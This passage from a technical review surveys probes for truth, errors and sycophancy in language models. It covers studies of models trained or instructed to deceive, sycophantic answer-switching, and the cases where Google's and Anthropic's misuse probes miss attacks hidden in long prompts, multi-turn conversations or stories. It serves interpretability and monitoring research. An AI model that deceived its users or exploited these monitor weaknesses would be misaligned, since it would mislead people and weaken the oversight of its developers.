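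In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in rules and planning, an ordinary decoder identified the context with an accuracy of about 0.9 after the picture appeared, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the monkeys could respond to the picture, ordinary decoding accuracy was also about 0.9, and cross-condition generalisation was about 0.8. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation was lower in all three brain areas tested, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly.

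Bernardi and colleagues found a similar gap in an artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could decode all 35 with accuracy close to 1, but only odd versus even and large versus small generalised better than chance to digits the classifier had not been trained on. A direction can therefore separate the classes in every condition without the conditions sharing a common signal.

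For language models, each combination of a task and a label is a condition. Training a probe on correct and wrong answers from some tasks and testing it on another task is then a form of cross-condition generalisation.

Bernardi and colleagues' second measure, the parallelism score, compares directions. They pair each condition in one context with a condition in the other, calculate the vector between the two conditions' average activity, and measure how parallel these vectors are across pairs. They repeat this for every way of pairing the conditions and report the highest score. They judge its significance by comparing it with scores from shuffled data. A fixed cutoff would be misleading because the highest of many scores tends to be above zero by chance.

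The natural equivalent of the parallelism score for correctness in two language-model tasks is the cosine between their mean-difference vectors. This cosine compares activation patterns instead of weights, so correlated noise does not change the directions being compared. The three tasks in the first table would have a parallelism score of 1, although the cosines between their best weights range from 0.10 to 0.74. In the brain data, high parallelism usually goes with good cross-condition generalisation, but those three tasks show that it does not guarantee transfer for a probe adapted to one task's noise.

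A score well below chance can also be evidence of shared structure. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports a decoder trained to tell whether a person's own character was on the left or right of the screen in a game about chasing prey. The decoder scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 when applied to prey the person was not chasing. Both scores were far outside the range for shuffled labels. The hippocampus seems to represent both prey positions along related directions, but with the sign reversed for the prey the person was not chasing.

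### An error signal shared by two human tasks

In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025) ran a transfer test on people much like those for correctness probes. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 21 participants during two tasks. Participants first judged, under time pressure, which of two squares contained more dots. They then judged, without time pressure, whether the second of two tones was higher or lower than the first, and rated their confidence. The researchers adjusted both tasks so that participants would be right about 84% of the time, and did not mention confidence until the visual task was over.

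A linear classifier trained to tell errors from correct responses in the visual task also did so in the auditory task, without retraining. It was trained on activity from 250 to 350 milliseconds after each response, and its AUROC in the auditory task was above chance from 457 to 625 milliseconds after the response. Classifiers trained on activity aligned to the appearance of the dots did not transfer. This suggests that the shared signal comes from evaluating the response rather than processing the image or sound.

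The classifier was better at recognising correct auditory responses than errors. It gave correct responses an error probability below 0.5, but the probability it gave errors was never significantly above 0.5. This may be partly because participants seldom noticed their auditory errors. On 77% of error trials, they rated their confidence somewhere between guessing and being certain they were right.

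On trials where participants thought they were right, higher error scores went with lower confidence, so the shared signal may be confidence rather than error. Correctness probes in language models have the same ambiguity. Both tasks required a choice between two options, so the experiment does not show that the signal would transfer to a very different kind of task.

Shared and task-specific signals can also exist in the same brain. For *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) scanned people as they rated their confidence in judgements of brightness and in memories of words and shapes. In 24 participants, activity in a network along the middle of the brain predicted confidence across both tasks, while patterns in the anterior prefrontal cortex predicted confidence only within each task.

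## Pooled training, erasure and intervention

Training one probe on several tasks at once may find a shared signal that single-task probes miss. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues report that a pooled probe works even on data where probes trained on other tasks fail. They also removed directions from the activations to see what the remaining ones could still predict. They conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work on all their datasets to ones that work on only one. Neither method shows that the model uses a direction, which researchers test by adding or removing the direction and checking whether the model's output changes.

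### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and took 4,000 short ethical examples from an existing dataset for the fifth.

| Kind of truth | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
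| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America is Steve Rogers | Captain America is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | It is wrong |

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and treated its answers as its beliefs. They repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in 8.5% of cases.

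The expectation-inverted dataset uses the prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies.

Logistic regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on their own datasets. They transferred well among the five kinds of truth, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that gave the best transfer among these datasets, which slightly favours this result. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. Of the probes trained on lies, the sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements and the expectation-inverted probe about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

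Some reversal is expected, because a probe that had learned only to classify true statements as lies would score 0 on ordinary statements. The score of 0.28 suggests that the expectation-inverted probe relies partly on whether a statement is true and partly on something else.

A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one dataset fails to find them.

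But the pooled probe can't be measuring only whether a statement is true. If it were, its AUROC would be 1 on ordinary statements and 0 on the expectation-inverted ones. Adding a feature that detects the dishonest prompt would not change either AUROC, because it would shift all the scores within a dataset by the same amount. The probe must use a feature that combines truth with the prompt, such as whether the statement is what the user asked for, or several features that each matter in only some datasets.

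Truth probes detect sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models. Ying and colleagues suggest that the training that turns a base model into an assistant separates sycophancy from other falsehoods in the model's representations, and that this may be why chat models flatter users more. The difference in detection appeared in three sizes of Llama, but in two Qwen models it appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights. The experiment also doesn't show that the change in representation causes the extra flattery.

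### One classifier without a shared feature

A pooled probe can work on every task even if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose activations have two entries. In task A, correct answers have the activation (1, 0) and wrong ones (−1, 0). In task B, correct answers have (0, 1) and wrong ones (0, −1).

| Probe trained on | Weights | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
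| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The probe from task A gives every answer in task B a score of 0, so it is no better than guessing. The pooled probe gives correct answers a score of 1 and wrong ones −1 in both tasks. In a third task, C, only a third entry varies. The probe pooled over A and B has weights (1, 1, 0), and its AUROC on C is 0.5. Training on all three tasks gives (1, 1, 1), which works on C only because the training data included labels from C.

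The same reasoning applies to any number of tasks. Let δ₁, …, δₙ be their mean-difference vectors. The gap between the average scores of the two classes in task i is w·δᵢ. If none of these vectors is a combination of the others, the equations

w·δᵢ = gᵢ for i = 1, …, n

have a solution for any gaps g₁, …, gₙ. Setting every gap to 1 gives a direction that separates the class averages in all the tasks. Setting one gap to 1 and the others to 0 gives a direction specific to one task. With ten datasets and 8,192 entries, both kinds of direction will almost always exist in this sense. The experiments add that the noise along these directions is small enough to classify new examples accurately.

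Ying and colleagues also suggest that universal directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones, as (1, 1) is in the example. They trained their pooled probe on labelled examples from every dataset they tested it on, so its success does not rule this out. The result shows that one classifier fits all the datasets, but not that it would work on a new one.

### Pooled probes on unseen tasks

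Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, ran the stricter test. They grouped 49 datasets into 17 tasks, trained probes on 14 of the tasks and tested them on the other three: answering short questions, summarising, and completing sentences or stories.

The probes take their input from attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, rather than from the residual stream. Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B. They then combined the heads that worked best on the training tasks into the input for one linear probe. The table gives average accuracy (%) over eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

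| Method | Whole test task left out | Only the test dataset left out | Test dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Mean difference | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 62.6 | 67.5 |

Pooling clearly helped. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA were close to chance on the test datasets, about 25 points below their accuracy on TruthfulQA itself. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if training on varied datasets cancels features specific to single datasets, as training on both affirmative and negated statements does in Bürger's account of truth directions.

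Liu and colleagues see the results as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, the boundary a linear probe uses to separate true from false. But the logistic regression probe kept only about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy when they left the test task out of training. Accuracy fell most on XSum, a news summarisation dataset, from 90% to 64%.

The wrong answers may explain some of that gap, because most were not the model's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues picked wrong options from multiple-choice questions or had another model, usually GPT-4, write convincing false answers. The correct answers came from the original datasets, so a probe could do well partly by recognising GPT-4's style.

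Azizian and colleagues also tested pooled probes on tasks left out of training, and these probes did much worse than probes trained on the target task. They pooled only six datasets, read late layers of the residual stream and tested the probes on the model's own errors. Any of these differences could explain why they were more pessimistic than Liu and colleagues.

The results of the three studies differ less than their conclusions. In the Azizian and Ying studies, a single probe worked almost as well as separate probes when the training pool included the target. In the Azizian and Liu studies, performance dropped when the pool excluded the target, but the sizes of the drops are hard to compare because one study measured AUROC and the other measured accuracy.

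### Two labels that agree in training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show what pooled training can fix. Each model received a secret bit, 0 or 1, in the system prompt and had to report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for this behaviour and only instructed others to deceive rivals.

In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on these conversations could represent either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for predicting the true bit and for predicting the answer the model should give must add up to 1.

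In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to deceive rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the last layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test examples. The information was therefore still there, although the near-zero score could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. The pooled probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much this contributed.

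The pooled direction still did not represent truth in general. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Pooled probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while probes trained on it reached 1.000. Pooling also required labelled examples of the model deceiving rivals, and a developer who has not yet caught a model lying would have none.

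### Removing one direction at a time

To find more than one truth direction, Ying and colleagues used a method they call Stratified INLP, based on iterative nullspace projection. It has five steps:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets and scale its weights to length 1. Call the result v.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along v, using h′ = h − (v·h)v.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations. Its weights are at right angles to v. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to find more directions.
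4. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets, to remove directions that only some datasets share.
5. Train probes on one dataset at a time, using what remains.

They removed five directions from the full set of datasets, then more from smaller groups. The main text lists 9 of these, and an appendix figure lists 17. The first of the five had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the other four also worked well across the datasets. Most directions from the last step worked well on their own dataset but were near chance on the others.

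The five general directions are perpendicular to one another, so the cosine between any two is 0, but each one classifies statements from all the datasets. If Azizian and colleagues had found these vectors by training on five separate tasks, they would have wrongly concluded that each task had its own truth direction.

Perpendicular directions can measure the same thing. For example, suppose two entries of the activations are each +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus independent noise with variances of 0.1 and 0.4. The formula Σ⁻¹δ gives the best weights, which are proportional to (4, 1) and have an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Removing this direction leaves only (−1, 4), which still has an AUROC of 0.95. The two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.79, which is also the covariance-weighted cosine of their weights.

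A raw cosine of 0 therefore does not show whether two probes detect the same information. Each of the five general directions could still be a different mixture of features from separate datasets.

### Removing one kind of truth

The method needs several rounds because it removes the direction of the probe's weights rather than that of the mean difference. In the last example, the mean difference points along (1, 1), so removing the weight direction, (4, 1), leaves part of it.

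Ying and colleagues also used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label and changes the activations as little as possible. For a label with two equally common classes, the formula is

h′ = h − δ × w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)

where w = Σ⁻¹δ and μ is the average activation. The formula measures the signal along the best weights, then subtracts it along the mean difference. Afterwards, both classes have the same average activation. In the example, h′ depends only on the difference between the two entries, in which truth cancels out, so one step is enough.

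Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Performance on the erased kind fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own datasets, but they now transferred to some datasets and failed on others.

The first result is weaker evidence for separate directions than it may seem, because erasing a two-class label removes only one of 8,192 dimensions. A probe for another kind of truth can still work after the erasure unless its mean difference is parallel to the erased one, so this result could occur even if the two kinds of truth shared most of their signal.

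The failures of transfer are more informative, because they show that some pairs of datasets had relied on a signal they shared with the erased dataset. To summarise the pattern, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that assigns a capacity to each possible group of datasets. The largest capacities went to directions shared by three to six datasets. But the fit penalises total capacity, and a direction shared by five datasets adds no more to the penalty than a direction used by only one. This favours shared directions over specific ones, so the estimated sizes of the groups are uncertain.

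### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding truth directions at layer 15 as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

On average, domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, so the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, so the ratio fell by about 7%. The domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the probability of the wrong one more.

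The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. They were minimal when it favoured the wrong answer, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than correcting its mistakes.

Ying and colleagues suggest that universal directions may be useful for monitoring behaviour but not for controlling it. The choice of test may also explain the difference, because all the questions were factual. This suits directions from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also came from data on sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. A test of resistance to flattery might rank the directions differently.

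### Steering one task with another task's direction

Steering can also test whether two tasks share a mechanism. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B handles out-of-date representations. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it after she leaves. The model must predict where she would look for it. In a second task, a photograph shows the truck's old location. In a third, a Python program copies a list before changing the original, and the model must output a value from the copy.

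For each task, Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between cases where the representation was out of date and cases where it was current. They used 22 attention heads that had affected the model's answers in the belief task. They then added the differences from one task while the model worked on another, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the alternative answer. Random directions of the same length served as a baseline. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

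| Task being steered | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

When the researchers assigned the same directions to the wrong heads, the effects almost disappeared. The tasks therefore seem to share part of a mechanism, even though one involves a person's belief and another contains only computer code. Choosing the heads from the belief task may have favoured that task and contributed to the uneven transfer.

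These directions are mean differences, not probe weights, and Sahin and colleagues do not claim that the directions represent truth. A belief in a story can be out of date even when no statement in the story is false.

Sahin and colleagues added a single false-belief direction to the residual stream when Alice's belief was correct, and the model's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%. A control direction calculated from shuffled labels lowered it to 78.2%, so about half the drop did not depend on the correct labels.

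Some evidence also connects instructed and spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports steering a model with directions taken from cases in which it was instructed to deceive. Subtracting one of these directions when the model had no such instruction lowered the rate of fabrication from 6.2% to 1.0% and deceptive omission from 49.7% to 25.6%. Random directions of the same strength gave rates of 4.5% to 7.0% for fabrication and 47.4% to 55.1% for deceptive omission.

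### Shared attention heads with different directions

Two tasks can also use the same parts of a model without sharing a direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) challenges the idea that sycophancy and lying have separate mechanisms. In twelve models, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changed when a user stated a false belief, and separately when the model read a false statement. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

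Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed at about 70%. The same heads were also among the most active when the model agreed with opinions on questions that have no correct answer. But the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14.

Pandey also addresses the poor transfer that Ying and colleagues found. Full probe weights for sycophancy and lying had a cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.44 to 0.73 for mean-difference vectors in six models. Shuffling the labels gave a baseline for these higher values, with a 95th percentile between 0.30 and 0.50. In Llama-3.1-8B, the observed cosine of 0.44 was only slightly above the baseline of 0.38.

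Probes trained on sycophancy detected false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the poor transfer in earlier work to the probes learning task-specific features as well as the shared signal.

The two studies also define sycophancy differently. Pandey's probe uses activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the user is wrong, whereas Ying and colleagues' probe predicts whether the model has abandoned its own answer. Pandey's test is therefore closer to testing transfer between two kinds of false statement, and that kind of transfer usually works well.

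### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Perpendicular directions can also interact inside the model, as Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They studied directions that influence whether a model refuses a harmful request. One was v, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. They found another, r, by searching for a direction perpendicular to v that also affected refusal.

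If v has length 1 and r·v = 0, removing v leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer:

r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h

Later layers then process the changed activation nonlinearly. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so the two directions are not causally independent in the model even though they are geometrically independent at one layer.

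Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one does not change the other's cosine with the activations at any layer considered. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, which suggests that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

They also found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all influenced refusal. Perpendicular directions can therefore affect the same behaviour, just as perpendicular truth directions can predict the same label, so comparing weights cannot establish how many mechanisms a model has.

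### When steering has no effect

A steering experiment can fail even if the model uses the information that a probe detects, for example because the intervention is too weak. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma model, adding the pooled direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a reward-trained Qwen model, the same method made 57% of answers truthful on trials where the true bit was 1, but at a strength above the maximum tested on Gemma.

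Strengthening an intervention can reverse its effect. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, subtracting one direction derived from the model's uninstructed deception lowered fabrication from 6.2% to 2.3%, but subtracting three times as much raised it to 35.8%.

The type of direction also matters for steering. Probe weights include entries that cancel noise, so adding the weights to an activation can change entries that have nothing to do with the signal. The mean difference is usually a better choice because it is closer to the change that occurs naturally when the label changes. The direction that detects best is not always the one that steers best. In Jayabahu's instructed Gemma model, varying the strength of the pooled direction moved the rate of truthful answers on trials with a true bit of 1 only between 37% and 52%. The direction trained on allies alone, which was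 the worse detector, moved it between 16% and 93%.

Even that larger effect does not show that the model uses the direction to represent truth. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, which could have made the model more likely to answer "1". A convincing test would also need to show that the intervention makes answers truthful when the true bit is 0.

Redundancy can also hide an effect, because other parts of a large model may compensate when a few heads stop working. In 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Pandey found no clear effect from replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages. But removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B raised sycophantic agreement by 27 percentage points.

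If intervening on a direction has no effect at several strengths, layers and token positions, and on more than one kind of behaviour, the model may not use that direction. It could still work as a monitor, because a monitor only needs to correlate with the state of interest. But a developer would have less reason to expect the correlation to hold on new tasks.

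## Probes as monitors in use

A monitor needs a working threshold as well as a high AUROC, and a threshold chosen on one task may fail on another. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published results for probes that monitor their own models. Each company trained its probes to detect a single kind of misuse, one for which it could produce many labelled examples.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

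Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. A probe with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 99,000 good outputs, it raises 4,950 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 900/5,850, or 15%. If recall drops to 60% on a new task and the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, the probe catches 600 bad outputs and raises 19,800 false alarms. Precision is then 3%, and a reviewer reads an average of 34 flagged outputs for each bad one, up from 6.5.

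Performance can get worse because the probe ranks outputs less well, all the scores have shifted, or both. The table separates these causes under two assumptions: scores within each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold stays where the developer set it on the original task.

| Situation | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
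| Original task | 0.98 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| All scores rise by 0.8 | 0.98 | 98% | 20% | 5% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Scores move and ranking gets worse | 0.78 | 60% | 20% | 3% |

In the second row, the monitor sends reviewers a large number of false alarms, and in the third it misses 39% of the bad outputs. In both cases, the AUROC is the same as on the original task. The trivia probe for Ministral 8B had a similar problem on questions about cities.

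A developer can sometimes correct a constant shift without labels. The monitor in the example flags 5.85% of outputs on the original task. If bad outputs are equally common on the new task, moving the threshold until the monitor again flags 5.85% restores the original recall and false-alarm rate. The same adjustment helps little in the last row, where the monitor would catch only about 31% of bad outputs. This method is also unsuitable for most correctness probes, because a model's error rate can differ greatly between tasks.

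### Thresholds on tasks left out of training

Azizian and colleagues tested whether careful calibration could make up for poor transfer. They trained a probe on six of their seven datasets, then used it to decide which of the model's answers to accept on the seventh. A false positive here is a wrong answer accepted as right, and recall is the share of right answers accepted. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

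The table compares three thresholds. The first is the probe's default. The second comes from split conformal prediction, which uses the scores of wrong answers in a calibration set to set the threshold so that at most 30% of such answers should pass. The third comes from a version of conformal prediction designed for many tasks. The table gives averages over the test tasks and five repetitions, along with the 80th percentile of the false-positive rate.

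| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal prediction | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Ordinary conformal prediction met the target on average, but in a fifth of cases the probe accepted about half of the wrong answers or more. The method's guarantee assumes that new examples resemble the calibration examples, and a new task breaks this assumption.

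The multi-task version stayed below the target but rejected 76% of the correct answers. As an error monitor, it would catch 91% of errors, but those rejected correct answers would be false alarms. Its guarantee also does not strictly cover a new dataset, because Azizian and colleagues got enough calibration tasks by splitting their datasets at random into pieces of 1,000 examples, and pieces of one dataset resemble each other far more than two datasets do.

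Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks answers poorly. The probe accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 18 percentage points with the default threshold, 31 with conformal prediction and 15 with the multi-task version. Accepting answers at random would give a difference of zero.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests using one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set each threshold on short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because real attacks are very rare. They kept the threshold fixed for all the tests.

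The table gives error rates in percent for five of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same text. In the automated attacks, another Gemini model rewrote each request as part of a story.

| Detector | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long prompts | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: automated attacks | False alarms: ordinary long prompts |
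|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
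| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The worst failure came with long prompts, where the ordinary linear probe missed 99% of attacks, compared with 14% of short attacks. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the team built the long attacks in a similar way. Averaging the probe's scores over so many tokens dilutes the signal from an attack. If a 500-token request scored 10 on each token and the other 899,500 tokens scored −1, the average would be −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

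Taking the highest moving average avoids dilution, but a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to produce a high score, so harmless prompts also score higher as they get longer. This probe raised false alarms on 14% of ordinary long prompts and on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Two changes fixed the problem with long prompts. One was to train an attention probe, which learns how much each token should count, on long prompts as well as short ones. This made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The other was to change how the probe combines tokens. The probe the team selected calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It did nearly as well without training on long prompts. Neither probe is linear, since both first pass the activations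 through a small neural network.

The other changes in input remained difficult, and no detector was best on every kind. The selected probe missed 42% of automated attacks and 26% of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included synthetic multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed 21% and 14% respectively, so some of the difficulty comes from the attacks rather than the probes.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. The best results came from a cascade, in which the probe handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the misuse probes now deployed in Gemini. The reported error rates were measured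 on test sets, not on the deployed system.

### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar cascade at Anthropic that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a true linear probe, which reads every layer of the model and updates its score as the model generates each token.

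The training data were mostly synthetic conversations, each with one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with many harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push a probe that scores every token to give those sentences high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the positions with the highest scores. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks. Using more than about a quarter of the available training data did not improve the probe.

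They tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts to extract harmful information, all from people whose attempts had not appeared in the training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

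The main advantage of probes was that they needed little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In a December 2025 trial, Anthropic ran the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system used the two scores together to flag 0.05% of the traffic for refusal. A probe with a 5% false-alarm rate works well as a first filter, though it would block too many replies if every alarm led to a refusal.

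People paid to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The trial on real traffic does not show how many of the refusals were justified or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

The Google and Anthropic results show that probes can generalise to new users, new attacks and, with the right design, much longer inputs. But the target stays the same, and neither system needs a probe trained on one task to work on an unrelated one, whereas a monitor for errors or deception often would.

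Demand for that kind of monitor is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes text-only monitors less dependable. Some newer tools need no labelled examples. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a method for translating activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

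### Moving a probe to another model

Developers replace their models often, and a probe's weights normally work only on the model that supplied its training activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a way to reuse a probe without labels from the new model. They choose several hundred examples as anchors and run them through both models. Each new activation then becomes a list of its angles to the anchors:

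angle to anchor i = arccos( g·aᵢ / (‖g‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

Here g combines the activations from all layers for the new example, and aᵢ combines them for anchor i. The list has one entry per anchor regardless of the model's size, so a linear probe trained on lists from one model can score lists from another.

Bakker and Louizos tested transferred probes on trivia, unsafe replies and mathematics. The probes kept an average of at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the same kind of list from the target model. In mathematics, they predicted whether a solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as ordinary probes trained on the target model's activations (0.779). Losses were larger for recall at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

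Anchors also improved transfer between tasks. Within a single model, ordinary probes trained on the MATH benchmark had an AUROC of 0.630 on GSM8K word problems, while anchored probes reached 0.753. When both the model and the dataset changed, anchored probes reached 0.705. This is further evidence that some failures of transfer come from how a probe reads the activations.

Probes transferred from other models can fail, and a developer would need labelled examples from the new model to discover this. Such probes were close to chance at predicting mathematical errors in GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the failure came from the transferred weights rather than from missing information.

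### What a second probe adds

Two probes on different models might seem to offer protection against each other's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often both members of a pair accept the same false claim. If the first probe accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

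where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose each probe accepts 20% of false claims. If the mistakes were independent, both would accept only 4%. With a correlation of 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for probes, both accept 8.5%. The second probe then catches 58% of the first one's mistakes instead of 80%.

The study covers 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, while both models in a pair accepted 13.3% when they gave their verdicts in text. The improvement came entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, because their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the text verdicts.

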